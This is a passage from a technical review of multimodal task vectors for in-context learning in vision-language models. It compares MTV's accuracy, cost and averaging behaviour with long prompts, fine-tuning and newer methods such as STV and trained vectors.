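| MANTIS-LLaMA3-8B | 36.3 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| **OK-VQA** | | | | |
| Qwen-VL | 58.6 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.4 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| MANTIS-LLaMA3-8B | 51.7 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

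On VizWiz, three of the models gained between 8.7 and 14.7 percentage points over their best prompt in the table. For MANTIS, demonstrations in the prompt lowered accuracy by about nine points, but activations recorded from such prompts raised it by almost fifteen. The model was evidently extracting useful information from the demonstrations that it could not use when they were in its prompt.

On OK-VQA, only VILA improved clearly. Qwen-VL matched its score with a four-demonstration prompt, while MANTIS and Idefics2 gained 0.3 and 0.6 points, or about 15 and 30 questions out of roughly 5,000. When Huang and colleagues repeated MTV on VizWiz with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.7 points, so differences this small may be due to chance.

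The table also stops at eight demonstrations, which makes MTV look better than it would against longer prompts. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues put up to 25 demonstrations in Qwen-VL's prompt, the most that fit in the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card. Accuracy on VizWiz reached 46.9% with 16 demonstrations and 49.8% with 25, while MTV scored 45.6% using 400.

The differences between these measurements and other groups' are larger than many of the gains. In this table, four demonstrations in the prompt raised Qwen-VL's accuracy on OK-VQA, but Ma and colleagues found that they lowered it. When Ngong and colleagues reran MTV on Qwen-VL, it scored 54.6% on VizWiz, nine points above the original figure, but on OK-VQA it gained only 2.0 points over no demonstrations. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in pictures, their MTV did 4.5 points worse than no demonstrations. Huang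 and colleagues report a gain of 8.6 points on the same dataset but don't name the model. The improvement on VizWiz has held up, but the size of MTV's benefit depends heavily on the model, dataset and setup.

### Species outside the demonstrations

In the tests on Flowers, with 102 species, and CUB, with 200 bird species, each prompt shows two labelled photographs of different species and then a third photograph, which the model has to match to one of the two species. Random guessing would be right half the time. Huang and colleagues made the vector from 30% of the species and tested it on the other 70%. The two labelled photographs stayed in the prompt, so here MTV supplements demonstrations. The mean activations came from 100 such prompts and the mask from another 100.

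| Model | Flowers, prompt only | Flowers, with MTV | CUB, prompt only | CUB, with MTV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-VL | 55.0 | 78.1 | 56.5 | 80.0 |
| Idefics2-8B | 82.8 | 83.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 87.4 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
| MANTIS-LLaMA3-8B | 87.4 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 89.7 |

The vector came from other species, so it cannot have supplied information about what the test species look like. Without it, Qwen-VL scored only slightly above chance and probably had trouble with the procedure, which was to compare the third photograph with the first two and answer with the right letter. The other models could already do this, and most gained only one or two points. A vector can therefore improve scores a lot without containing any facts that the test requires.

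### Longer prompts and more passes

MTV can use more demonstrations by putting more in each pass or by making more passes. Using 100 passes, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen-VL's accuracy on VizWiz was highest with 16 demonstrations per pass. With four per pass, accuracy peaked at 250 passes, or 1,000 demonstrations in total. In their appendix, they also increased both together. In this table, an ordinary prompt contains as many demonstrations as one MTV pass. The first two rows are averages over five random seeds.

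| Demonstrations per pass | Ordinary prompt | MTV, 100 passes | MTV, 200 passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 41.3 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| 8 | 42.9 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| 25 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 51.4 |

At 100 passes, MTV scores 3.9 to 7.5 points higher than an ordinary prompt of the same length. This is a fairer comparison than one between 400 compressed demonstrations and eight in a prompt.

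Longer passes help more than additional ones. With 800 demonstrations in total, 100 passes of eight score 2.1 points higher than 200 passes of four. Going from four to 25 demonstrations per pass adds 11.2 points at 100 passes. Doubling the number of passes adds 3.1 points when the passes are shortest and almost nothing at 20 demonstrations per pass, and it lowers the score by five points at 25. The formula for the mean suggests a reason for most of this pattern, because more passes only remove noise around $s_N$, while longer ones change $s_N$. It does not explain the drop at 25, which may be due to the inconsistent head search, particularly as that figure has no reported spread over seeds.

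The choice of demonstrations had an even larger effect. Huang and colleagues replaced random selection with facility location, an algorithm that picks a subset so that every example in the full collection is similar to at least one selected example. MTV's accuracy on VizWiz rose from 45.6% to 58.1%, higher than any result in the table above. Bad demonstrations had less effect. When one of the four demonstrations in each pass came from the wrong dataset, MTV lost 2.2 points on VizWiz and 0.1 on OK-VQA, compared with 1.0 and 0.5 for an ordinary prompt.

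On Flowers, accuracy stopped improving at 100 examples, although Huang and colleagues tried up to 500. For VILA, averaging made little difference. Activations from a single pass with four demonstrations gave 57.4% on VizWiz and 40.0% on OK-VQA, compared with 55.2% and 40.6% when averaged over 100 passes. An ordinary prompt with four demonstrations scored 39.3% and 35.6%. The head search could account for much of the gap between the ordinary prompt and the single pass, because it learns from labelled examples that the ordinary prompt doesn't use.

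The images made it impossible to compare MTV with a prompt that contained all 400 demonstrations, but text is short enough. With Llama 3 8B, Huang and colleagues tried ten demonstrations in the prompt, then 400, then MTV with four in each of 100 passes:

| Task | 10 in prompt | 400 in prompt | MTV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English to Spanish | 65.2 | 68.5 | 76.7 |
| Antonyms | 56.0 | 57.6 | 61.7 |

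MTV beat the long prompt by 8.2 and 4.1 points. Going from ten to 400 demonstrations in the prompt had added only 3.3 and 1.6 points, so many-shot prompting helps little on these tasks. MTV also had the advantage of its head search.

### Reusing the mask, and fine-tuning

Finding the mask takes far longer than averaging the activations, so reusing one mask for several tasks would save time. Huang and colleagues combined VILA's mask from VizWiz with mean activations from OK-VQA. Accuracy on OK-VQA was 38.3%, compared with 40.6% using a mask made for that dataset and 36.5% using eight demonstrations in the prompt. On CUB, accuracy was 89.9% with a mask from Flowers and 89.7% with CUB's own. The tasks in each pair are similar, so these results don't show how well a mask would transfer between tasks with less in common.

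Huang and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an upper bound. They fine-tuned Qwen-VL on as many VizWiz examples as MTV uses, and its accuracy on VizWiz rose from 35.2% to 62.0%, well above MTV's 45.6%. On OK-VQA, however, the fine-tuned model fell from 58.6% to 25.1%. They contrast this with MTV's 62.0% on OK-VQA, but that vector was made from OK-VQA examples, while the model was fine-tuned only on VizWiz. A fairer test would apply the VizWiz vector to OK-VQA, where it might also do badly. The practical advantage of MTV is that removing the vector restores the original model.

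Training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, avoids most of the damage. When Ma and colleagues used it to train Qwen-VL on VizWiz, the model scored 44.3% on that dataset, slightly below the 45.6% for MTV. It scored 57.7% on OK-VQA, which it had not trained on, a drop of less than a point.

MTV also did much better than two earlier kinds of task vector. On VizWiz, Qwen-VL scored 36.4% with a function vector and 37.0% with an adaptation of the method from Hojel and colleagues, barely above the 35.2% it scored without either. However, the comparison favours MTV. The adaptation used just ten passes with one demonstration each, and for the function vector, Huang and colleagues used layer 20, as recommended for similar models, without searching for a better one.

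### Time and memory

Once the vector is ready, a query should cost about as much as one without demonstrations. Huang and colleagues measured the time and memory that VILA needed on VizWiz:

| | No demonstrations | 4 in prompt | 8 in prompt | 16 in prompt | MTV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minutes per 100 runs | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 17.4 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 19.8 |

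MTV uses the most memory while preparing the vector. Afterwards, it uses no more memory than a model without demonstrations, and it should take no more time to run.

The head search is the slow part. Ma and colleagues measured 100 minutes for Qwen-VL on VizWiz, and Ngong and colleagues report two to five hours for the versions they used. If a query with MTV takes as long as one without demonstrations, MTV saves about two minutes per hundred queries compared with putting eight demonstrations in the prompt. At that rate, it takes about 5,000 queries to make up for a 100-minute search. The figure is rough because the measurements come from different models and graphics cards, but it means that MTV saves time only for someone who expects to ask the same kind of question thousands of times, or who already has a mask from a similar task.

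## Whether an averaged vector learns from many examples

According to Huang and colleagues, MTV lets a model "learn more nuanced properties of the task from seeing many examples", 400 of them in the main experiments. The model reads only four at a time, so this conclusion depends on a chain of reasoning:

1. In each pass, the activations at the last token represent the task.
2. Averaging keeps what the passes have in common and removes what is peculiar to each.
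3. Every additional pass adds information about the task.
4. The average therefore does what a prompt with all the demonstrations would do.

Averaging keeps what the passes share. But a recorded activation often captures only part of the task, and extra passes add much less than one would expect from their number. The average also differs from a long prompt in ways that more passes can't fix.

### How much of a prompt the vector captures

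If the recorded activations fully represented the task, a model with the vector would answer exactly as it does with the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues came fairly close on tasks with one-word answers, but Yang and colleagues describe naturally formed task vectors as often weak and mixed with information about the query. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured the difference directly. For demonstrations $Z$ and queries $x$, they compute

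$$d = \mathbb{E}_x \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P_{\text{prompt}}(\cdot \mid x, Z) \,\|\, P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x, Z) \big) \right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the model gives every label the same probability in both cases. Across four existing methods, vectors with a smaller divergence generally gave higher accuracy.

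None of the vectors matched the prompt overall. The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight text-classification datasets, with 30 demonstrations.

| | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No demonstrations | 59.15 | 63.48 |
| Function vector | 60.02 | 66.75 |
| Original task vector | 69.40 | 70.75 |
| Vector calculated for each query | 79.46 | 75.46 |
| Full prompt | 82.97 | 82.66 |

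The original task vector produced 43% of the prompt's improvement in Llama 2 and 38% in Llama 3.1. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, the prompt raised Llama 2's accuracy from 49.80% to 82.28%, while the vector left it at 49.72%, no better than guessing.

Kwon and colleagues designed the method in the fourth row to reduce the divergence. It uses the activation for the current query to predict how the demonstrations would have changed that activation, so each query gets its own vector. With these vectors, the improvement rises to 85% and 62% of the prompt's improvement. Much of the demonstrations' effect seems to depend on the query, which a single stored vector cannot take into account.

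### What the passes share

The averaged vector must retain something about the examples behind it, because choosing a representative set of demonstrations raised MTV's accuracy on VizWiz by 12.5 points. This conflicts with a strict reading of the usual view, given in *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), that task vectors appear to encode the abstract task independently of particular examples. Under that reading, 400 demonstrations would teach the model no more than the few it needs to recognise the task.

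An averaged vector also retains information that has little to do with the task, such as the layout of the prompt. When the right behaviour varies between queries, the average can fall between the alternatives. For example, some VizWiz photographs are so blurred that the correct response is "unanswerable", while others have answers such as "tomato soup". If a head produces different activations in these two cases, their mean may match neither.

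Ma and colleagues criticise MTV for losing detail through averaging. They group the recorded activations into clusters and choose one cluster's centre for each head, which adds 9.1 points on VizWiz. They use labelled examples to choose the centres, so some of the gain may come from this extra fitting rather than from recovering the detail that averaging lost.

### The limit of many passes

As the number of passes $T$ grows, the mean settles on $s_N$, the head's average response to prompts with $N$ demonstrations. If each pass draws its demonstrations $D_1, \dots, D_N$ and its query $Q$ independently from the same task, the law of large numbers gives

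$$\mu_T \;\longrightarrow\; s_N = \mathbb{E}\left[ z(D_1, \dots, D_N, Q) \right].$$

With $N = 4$, a million passes would give an extremely accurate measurement of what four demonstrations do on average.

Averaging the first 100 passes eliminates 99% of the squared error of a single pass, and the next 300 eliminate only another 0.75%. If the demonstrations come from a fixed collection, the average converges to the mean over all prompts that the collection can produce, and a larger collection represents the task better. MTV therefore uses its 400 demonstrations to estimate the average effect of a prompt with four demonstrations.

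A good estimate is still useful because any four demonstrations may be a poor selection, with three blurred photographs or the same answer twice, and averaging over many selections reduces the effect of a poor one. This may partly explain why MTV scores higher than an ordinary prompt of the same length as one of its passes.

A prompt that contains all the demonstrations works differently, even in a single attention head. Let $r_j$ be the score that the head gives token $j$ for its relevance to the last token, so that the attention weight of token $j$ is proportional to $e^{r_j}$. Divide the long prompt into the same $T$ batches, and let $S_t$ be the sum of $e^{r_j}$ over batch $t$. If we ignore the query's own tokens and suppose that each demonstration has the same internal vectors in both cases, the head's output for the long prompt is

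$$z_{\text{long}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{S_t}{S_1 + \dots + S_T}\, z_t, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \mu_T = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the output from batch $t$ alone. The long prompt also produces an average, but the current query decides how much each batch counts. In MTV, every batch counts equally, and each $z_t$ comes from a different query that has nothing to do with the current one.

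In the earlier example of the bank that sorts its customers' messages, only one batch in a hundred might contain a message about a swallowed card. A new customer then writes that the machine has kept their card. If the head scores the matching batch 99 times as high as each of the others, that batch supplies half of the output for the long prompt, since 99 / (99 + 99) = 0.5, whereas in MTV it supplies one hundredth.

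Another advantage of the long prompt is that the model can use earlier demonstrations when it processes later ones. It can compare a message labelled "card_delivery" with a similar one labelled "card_lost" and work out how the bank distinguishes the two labels. In MTV, the model cannot make this comparison when the messages are in different batches, and extra passes cannot make up for this.

For classification, letting examples attend to each other across batches seems to matter less than letting the query attend to the relevant ones. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), Bertsch and colleagues divided long prompts into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to nearby blocks and the first one, and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that long prompts help mainly because the query can find relevant examples. Averaging removes this ability. Very small blocks were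 an exception. On BANKING77, many blocks of fewer than ten examples did worse than a single block. MTV's standard passes fall in this range, with four examples each.

*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) objects that this experiment covered only classification and that the comparison may have been biased, because block attention gives the model access to more demonstrations. Chung and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They found that demonstrations similar to the query helped with classification but not with reasoning, so on harder tasks, comparing examples with one another may matter more than finding the closest match.

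### Tasks that suit an average

There is one case in which MTV really would use all 400 demonstrations. Suppose a head's output is simply an average of one contribution $g(D_i)$ from each demonstration, plus a term $c(Q)$ for the query:

$$z(D_1, \dots, D_N, Q) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g(D_i) + c(Q).$$

The mean over $T$ passes then contains the average of $g$ over all $NT$ demonstrations, as the activation from one long prompt would, and only the query term differs. Real heads don't behave so simply, but some properties of a task come close to fitting this description. The typical length of an answer, its language, the set of labels and their frequencies can all be estimated from each batch and then averaged.

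VizWiz depends on such conventions. Answers may have at most ten tokens, and the model must sometimes respond "unanswerable". Huang and colleagues put an instruction about this response in every prompt, including those for the methods they compared with MTV. The model therefore did not need demonstrations to learn that the response was allowed, though they could still teach it how often to use it. On OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge, three of the four models gained little or nothing over their best short prompt.

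On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, accuracy rose from 19.1% without demonstrations to 34.9% with MTV, compared with 26.4% with eight demonstrations in the prompt. This gain is harder to interpret than some of the others because the model may have read the charts better or only given its answers in the expected form.

An average is a poor way to store many separate facts. If 400 demonstrations each give the code for a different product, a query needs only one of those codes. The model can look it up in a long prompt, but an average mixes it with the other 399. Rare cases have the same problem, because a label that appears once in 400 demonstrations affects only one pass in a hundred. An averaged vector can still succeed at naming capital cities because the model learned those facts during training, so the vector only has to convey which kind of fact to give.

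Vectors also do worse when the model has to estimate a rule from numbers. Kwon and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a linear regression task. Its mean squared error was 3.97 with a full prompt and ranged from 5.13 to 5.97 across the five kinds of vector.

### One demonstration blended from many

Dong and colleagues offer a more precise account of what a task vector can represent. Their linear combination conjecture is that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration, which the model makes by blending the real ones. In a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention, where inputs and outputs are vectors, the prediction for a query $x$ is proportional to

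$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, (x_i^\top x).$$

Each demonstration's answer $y_i$ counts according to how similar its input $x_i$ is to the query. A task vector blends the demonstrations before the query arrives, using weights $\beta_i$:

$$\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i, \qquad \text{prediction} \propto \bar y\, (\bar x^\top x).$$

This prediction always lies along $\bar y$, so the query can change the prediction's length or reverse its sign but cannot select a different answer. The matrix $\bar y \bar x^\top$ has rank one, while the full set of demonstrations can produce a matrix of much higher rank.

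If the conjecture is right, task vectors will fail when a task runs in both directions. Suppose the prompt contains `a → A, B → b, c → C`, so the model must switch the case of every letter. Dong and colleagues call this a bijection task. If $x$ stands for "a" and $y$ for "A", a matrix $W$ must satisfy $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. When $W$ has rank one, all its outputs lie along one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice must return $x$, so $c^2 = 1$, and either $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Copying fits the first solution, and Dong and colleagues suggest that antonyms fit the second.

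They tested this on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. For each pair of tasks, they measured accuracy in each direction alone and then with the two directions mixed. This table gives most of the results:

| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, reverse | Prompt, mixed | Vector, mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
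| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past tense | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying letters | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The theory predicts both exceptions. But mixing the directions also made the tasks harder with the full prompt. Over the eight tasks other than copying and antonyms, average accuracy fell from 92% to 69% with the prompt and from 85% to 42% with the vector. The vector's failure is clearest on letter case, where accuracy with the prompt was still 100%. The vector usually led the model to the right letter but didn't indicate which case to use.

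A simpler explanation could also account for much of this. Dong and colleagues recorded the vector from prompts that each ended with a query in one direction or the other. If the query was a capital letter, the activation at the last arrow may already have contained the instruction to produce a lower-case one. Such a vector would work for about half of the new queries, whatever the rank of the matrix. Copying and antonyms would again be exceptions, because their instruction is the same in both directions. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but under either one, a single stored activation cannot adapt to the query.

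Larger models also did worst on the mixed tasks. The next table, also in percentages, compares adding a vector to an otherwise empty prompt with giving one real demonstration and no vector.

| Type of task | Llama 13B, vector | Llama 13B, one demonstration | Pythia 12B, vector | Pythia 12B, one demonstration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts | 68.8 | 69.5 | 63.3 | 61.8 |
| Letters and lists | 86.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 | 72.8 |
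| Translation | 73.5 | 57.8 | 62.1 | 43.3 |
| Grammar | 85.2 | 56.2 | 82.6 | 57.1 |
| Mixed directions | 50.7 | 44.8 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The averaged vector often works much better than a single real demonstration. On grammar, it beat one demonstration by 29 points in Llama 13B. But it did not match the ten demonstrations it was made from. Across all tasks, it averaged 72.3%, about the same as two demonstrations in the prompt (72.9%) and well below four (81.5%).

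If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should act as several demonstrations. Dong and colleagues tested this by inserting a different vector at every arrow in a prompt with a few real demonstrations. With four demonstrations, Llama 13B averaged 84.7% with a vector at only the last arrow and 85.6% with vectors at all five. On mixed directions, it improved from 70.4% to 72.5%. Pythia 12B gained only 0.3 points on average. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gains to the last arrow having the most influence on the answer.

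The proof applies to simplified transformers, and the experiments used vectors that replace the whole activation at one layer. MTV inserts separate averages into many heads while the other heads process the query, so the rank-one limit does not carry over directly. But those other heads must do all the computation that depends on the query, without access to the averaged demonstrations.

### Steering vectors from long prompts

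The limit $s_N$ depends on $N$, so longer passes could still produce a better vector. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) includes a small experiment on this, but with contrastive steering vectors rather than task vectors.

Their main experiments concern personas. The model sees statements that a psychopath or a narcissist might make and has to say whether it would say them too. Each demonstration gives the answer that fits the persona. Bigelow and colleagues model the odds that the model adopts the persona as

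$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $m$ is the strength of the steering vector, and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are numbers they fit to the data. Demonstrations add evidence, with each one counting for less than the one before. Steering shifts the starting point by a fixed amount, whatever the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results that they had held back from the fitting.

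By this formula, a vector can replace many demonstrations, and solving $a\,m = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ for $N$ gives the number that would have the same effect. This works because a persona is a single tendency that the model can have more or less of. Even for a persona, stronger steering eventually breaks the model's behaviour, and its answers drift towards chance.

In an appendix, Bigelow and colleagues calculated steering vectors from prompts with up to 128 demonstrations. The vectors became much longer after the first demonstration and then grew slowly in most layers. Their directions also shifted suddenly at the first demonstration and gradually after that. When the researchers scaled all the vectors to the length of the one made without demonstrations, those made with demonstrations had a weaker effect than before scaling. This effect increased only slightly as the number of demonstrations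 rose.

Bigelow and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive and leave it unexplained. Scaling the vectors to equal length and subtracting within each contrasting pair may each have removed part of what the demonstrations contributed. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about how MTV would respond to longer passes, which did help in MTV's own tests. The experiment does show that more demonstrations do not automatically make a stronger vector.

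### How much the head mask contributes

MTV's gains may come largely from its head mask, since the head search learns from labelled examples that the ordinary prompts don't use. Replacing a head's output with a constant also removes whatever the head normally contributes. If some heads' outputs lower accuracy on VizWiz photographs, the search can raise it by replacing them, and the replacement values may hardly matter.

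Several results fit this explanation. With VILA, one pass worked about as well as 100, and demonstrations from the wrong dataset barely hurt Qwen-VL's performance. On translation and antonyms, MTV scored higher than a prompt with all 400 demonstrations. If the vector only did what the long prompt does, it should have scored about the same, so something else must have helped.

Other results suggest that the averages do matter. VILA kept most of its gain on OK-VQA when it used a mask from VizWiz, so most of that gain did not require a mask made with OK-VQA labels. But the VizWiz mask may have switched off heads that reduce performance on both datasets.

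Better evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who select the heads that respond most strongly to demonstrations, without using labels. Before they added the choice between clusters, this raised Qwen-VL's accuracy on VizWiz from 35.2% to 49.2%, which is 3.6 points higher than MTV with its fitted mask. Accuracy fell sharply when they used more than 300 heads, so the result still depends on some tuning.

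A direct test would repeat the head search with different contents: random numbers with the same spread, averages from an unrelated task, and averages from prompts without demonstrations. If any of these performed as well as MTV, the demonstrations could not be responsible for the gain. Huang and colleagues report no such test. In the closest equivalent for text, Hendel and colleagues' vectors overrode conflicting demonstrations. The contents clearly mattered there, and the method had no fitted mask. But in a Qwen model, mismatched function vectors had a larger effect than the correct one, so MTV needs a control of this kind.

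### Long prompts and the argument from cost

There is little evidence comparing MTV with long prompts. For images, the longest prompt that Huang and colleagues tried had 25 demonstrations. Ma and colleagues list the same VizWiz accuracy as Huang and colleagues, 49.8%, for 32 demonstrations, but adding the query's photograph would make 33 images, one more than fits in Qwen-VL's context window. Only the comparison on translation and antonyms put hundreds of demonstrations in the prompt, and there even the long prompt gained little from them.

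Researchers could now run a fairer test, since 400 image demonstrations fit in the context windows of many newer models. The test would be most informative on tasks where accuracy keeps rising with more demonstrations, such as BANKING77. The labelled examples used in the head search should also be available for the long prompt.

Defenders of task vectors can reply that a vector does not have to match a long prompt if it takes much less time and computation. Kwon and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B at 0.224 seconds per query with 30 demonstrations in the prompt and 0.024 seconds with the original task vector. Making the vector took 28 seconds, so it saved time after about 140 queries. The difference is larger with images. According to Ma and colleagues, going from four to 32 demonstrations multiplied Qwen-VL's computation by up to 25 and its running time by up to eight, while their own vectors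 added almost nothing to what a query without demonstrations requires.

This argument is strong for a task that consists mainly of a format or a set of labels. When accuracy depends on finding the right example, the saving comes with lower accuracy. Kwon and colleagues measured the faster vector as about 12 points less accurate than the prompt.

Long prompts have also become faster to use. In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) store the model's intermediate results for groups of demonstrations and retrieve the relevant groups for each query. Their method takes about as long per query as a fine-tuned model and keeps, on average, more than 95% of the accuracy of the best method they tested. Unlike an averaged vector, it can use different examples for different queries. But it still stores intermediate results for every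 demonstration, so a task vector needs much less memory.

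## Vectors that are selected or trained instead of averaged

A task-vector method needs values to insert and places to insert them. MTV inserts averages and searches only for the heads that receive them. Newer methods also search for the values or train them, and most score higher than MTV. Their results help show whether averages are poor values or whether MTV inserts good values in poor places. These methods also matter for privacy, because a value that isn't an average over many prompts may depend much more on a single example.

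Choosing heads and building a vector are partly separate decisions. On Gemma 2 2B, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests combinations of two ways of choosing heads and two ways of building a vector. For almost every task, the best combination took its heads from one method and its vector from the other.

### Choosing values from clusters

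Ma and colleagues choose both the heads and the values in Sensitivity-Aware Task Vectors (STV), which they introduced in November 2025. In this name, "sensitivity" means how strongly a head responds to demonstrations. It has nothing to do with sensitivity in differential privacy, which measures how far one record can change a result. The method has four steps:

1. Run each of $T$ queries $q_t$ twice, once after four demonstrations $D_t$ and once alone. Score every head by the average size of the change in its activation at the last token,
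$$\Delta_{\ell h} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| z_{\ell h}(D_t, q_t) - z_{\ell h}(q_t) \right\|_2,$$
and keep the 64 heads with the highest scores.
2. For each of these heads, collect the activations from the runs with demonstrations and sort them into 16 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its cluster, and repeats. The 16 centres are the candidate values.
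3. Give every candidate a probability. Draw one candidate per head, insert all 64, and measure the loss on a labelled example. REINFORCE, the algorithm behind MTV's head search, then makes candidates from low-loss draws more likely.
4. Keep the most probable candidate for each head and insert it for every new query.

The score in the first step averages the sizes of the changes, so a head can rank high even if demonstrations shift its activation in opposite directions for different queries. If the formula averaged the changes themselves, opposite changes could cancel.

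STV clusters the activations, so it can avoid inserting a mean that falls between those for readable and unreadable photographs. But it inserts the same cluster centre for every query photograph, the one that works better overall.

The table gives accuracy in percent. DTD is a collection of photographs of textures, and neither task-vector method had demonstrations in the prompt.

| | VizWiz | OK-VQA | DTD | Flowers | CUB |
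|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Qwen-VL** | | | | | |
| No demonstrations | 35.2 | 57.8 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| 4 in prompt | 42.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| MTV | 45.6 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
| STV | 58.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| **Idefics2-8B** | | | | | |
| No demonstrations | 31.3 | 52.4 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 88.7 |
| 4 in prompt | 40.8 | 51.5 | 89.1 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| MTV | 52.5 | 53.0 | 89.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
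| STV | 60.6 | 54.1 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 90.2 |

Across the five datasets, STV scores on average 4.8 points higher than MTV with Qwen-VL and 3.2 points higher with Idefics2. Much of this gain comes from VizWiz, and without that dataset the average gains are 2.8 and 2.0 points.

Even STV's 12.7-point lead over MTV on VizWiz depends on which MTV result one uses. It would shrink to 3.7 points with the higher score that Ngong and colleagues got when they reran MTV. The lead is also smaller with better demonstrations. When they are selected by facility location, STV reaches 61.9% and MTV 58.1%, a difference of 3.8 points. On OK-VQA, Huang and colleagues' own score for MTV, 62.0%, is level with STV's.

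The time saving is clearer. Choosing the heads takes 88 seconds, compared with 6,000 for MTV's search, because it needs only ordinary runs of the model. Searching for the values takes additional time. After that, both methods take 0.49 seconds per query and use 19.8 gigabytes of memory.

### Training the values directly

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang and colleagues don't record any activations. They add an adjustable vector $\theta$ to the model's activation at a chosen layer and token, and use gradient descent to minimise

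$$-\sum_{(x, y)} \log p(y \mid x, \theta),$$

where $x$ is a query without demonstrations and $y$ is its correct answer. The model's weights stay fixed. For antonyms, Yang and colleagues trained on 240 examples and used another 160 to decide when to stop.

They tested seven datasets: capital cities, capital letters, antonyms, and four kinds of text classification. The next table gives average accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B. All single-layer vectors went into layer 16 of 32. When inserting vectors in several places, Yang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each place.

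| Where the vector goes | Original task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last token | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Fourth token | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five tokens | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| Last token, with 8 demonstrations in prompt | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

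Eight demonstrations alone scored slightly under 80%, so the trained vector improved on that result and the recorded vectors lowered it. Trained vectors failed only when they were inserted into many tokens and layers at once, probably because they overfitted the simplest tasks.

The gap of 46 points in the first row exaggerates the weakness of recorded vectors. Layer 16 may not suit them, and Hendel and colleagues chose the best layer using development examples. Still, in a test of every layer, trained vectors scored higher at each one. They are also trained on hundreds of labelled examples, while the recorded vectors come from prompts with eight demonstrations. Training a vector is a very small form of fine-tuning, and the vector's accuracy reveals little about how well a model learns from demonstrations in a prompt.

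Yang and colleagues also investigated how the vector produces the answer. Each later attention head multiplies the vector by two of the head's matrices and passes the product on. The team summed these products over all the later heads and inserted the sum in place of the original vector. This recovered much of the original vector's gain in Llama 3.1 8B and in four of seven other models. In all eight models, disabling the 10% of heads that mattered most to the answer reduced accuracy far more than disabling a random 10%.

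They then fitted a linear map from the inserted vector to the resulting change in the final layer and split the map into a rotation and a stretch. Vectors in early layers look unrelated to the task until the rotation turns them towards the label words. Vectors in late layers already point that way, and the model mostly stretches them.

A vector's direction therefore depends heavily on the answers it has to make more likely. When Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on one true-or-false dataset to another, the model answered with the right words but chose between them about as well as guessing would, scoring 46%. On tasks with other labels, it scored between 0% and 1.3%.

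### Better places for the same averages

Trained vectors change the values and the amount of labelled data together, so they can't show how good the averages were. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, provide a cleaner comparison. Their method, SITE, averages head activations as MTV does, but replaces the yes-or-no mask with a weight $\alpha_{\ell h}$ between 0 and 1 for every head:

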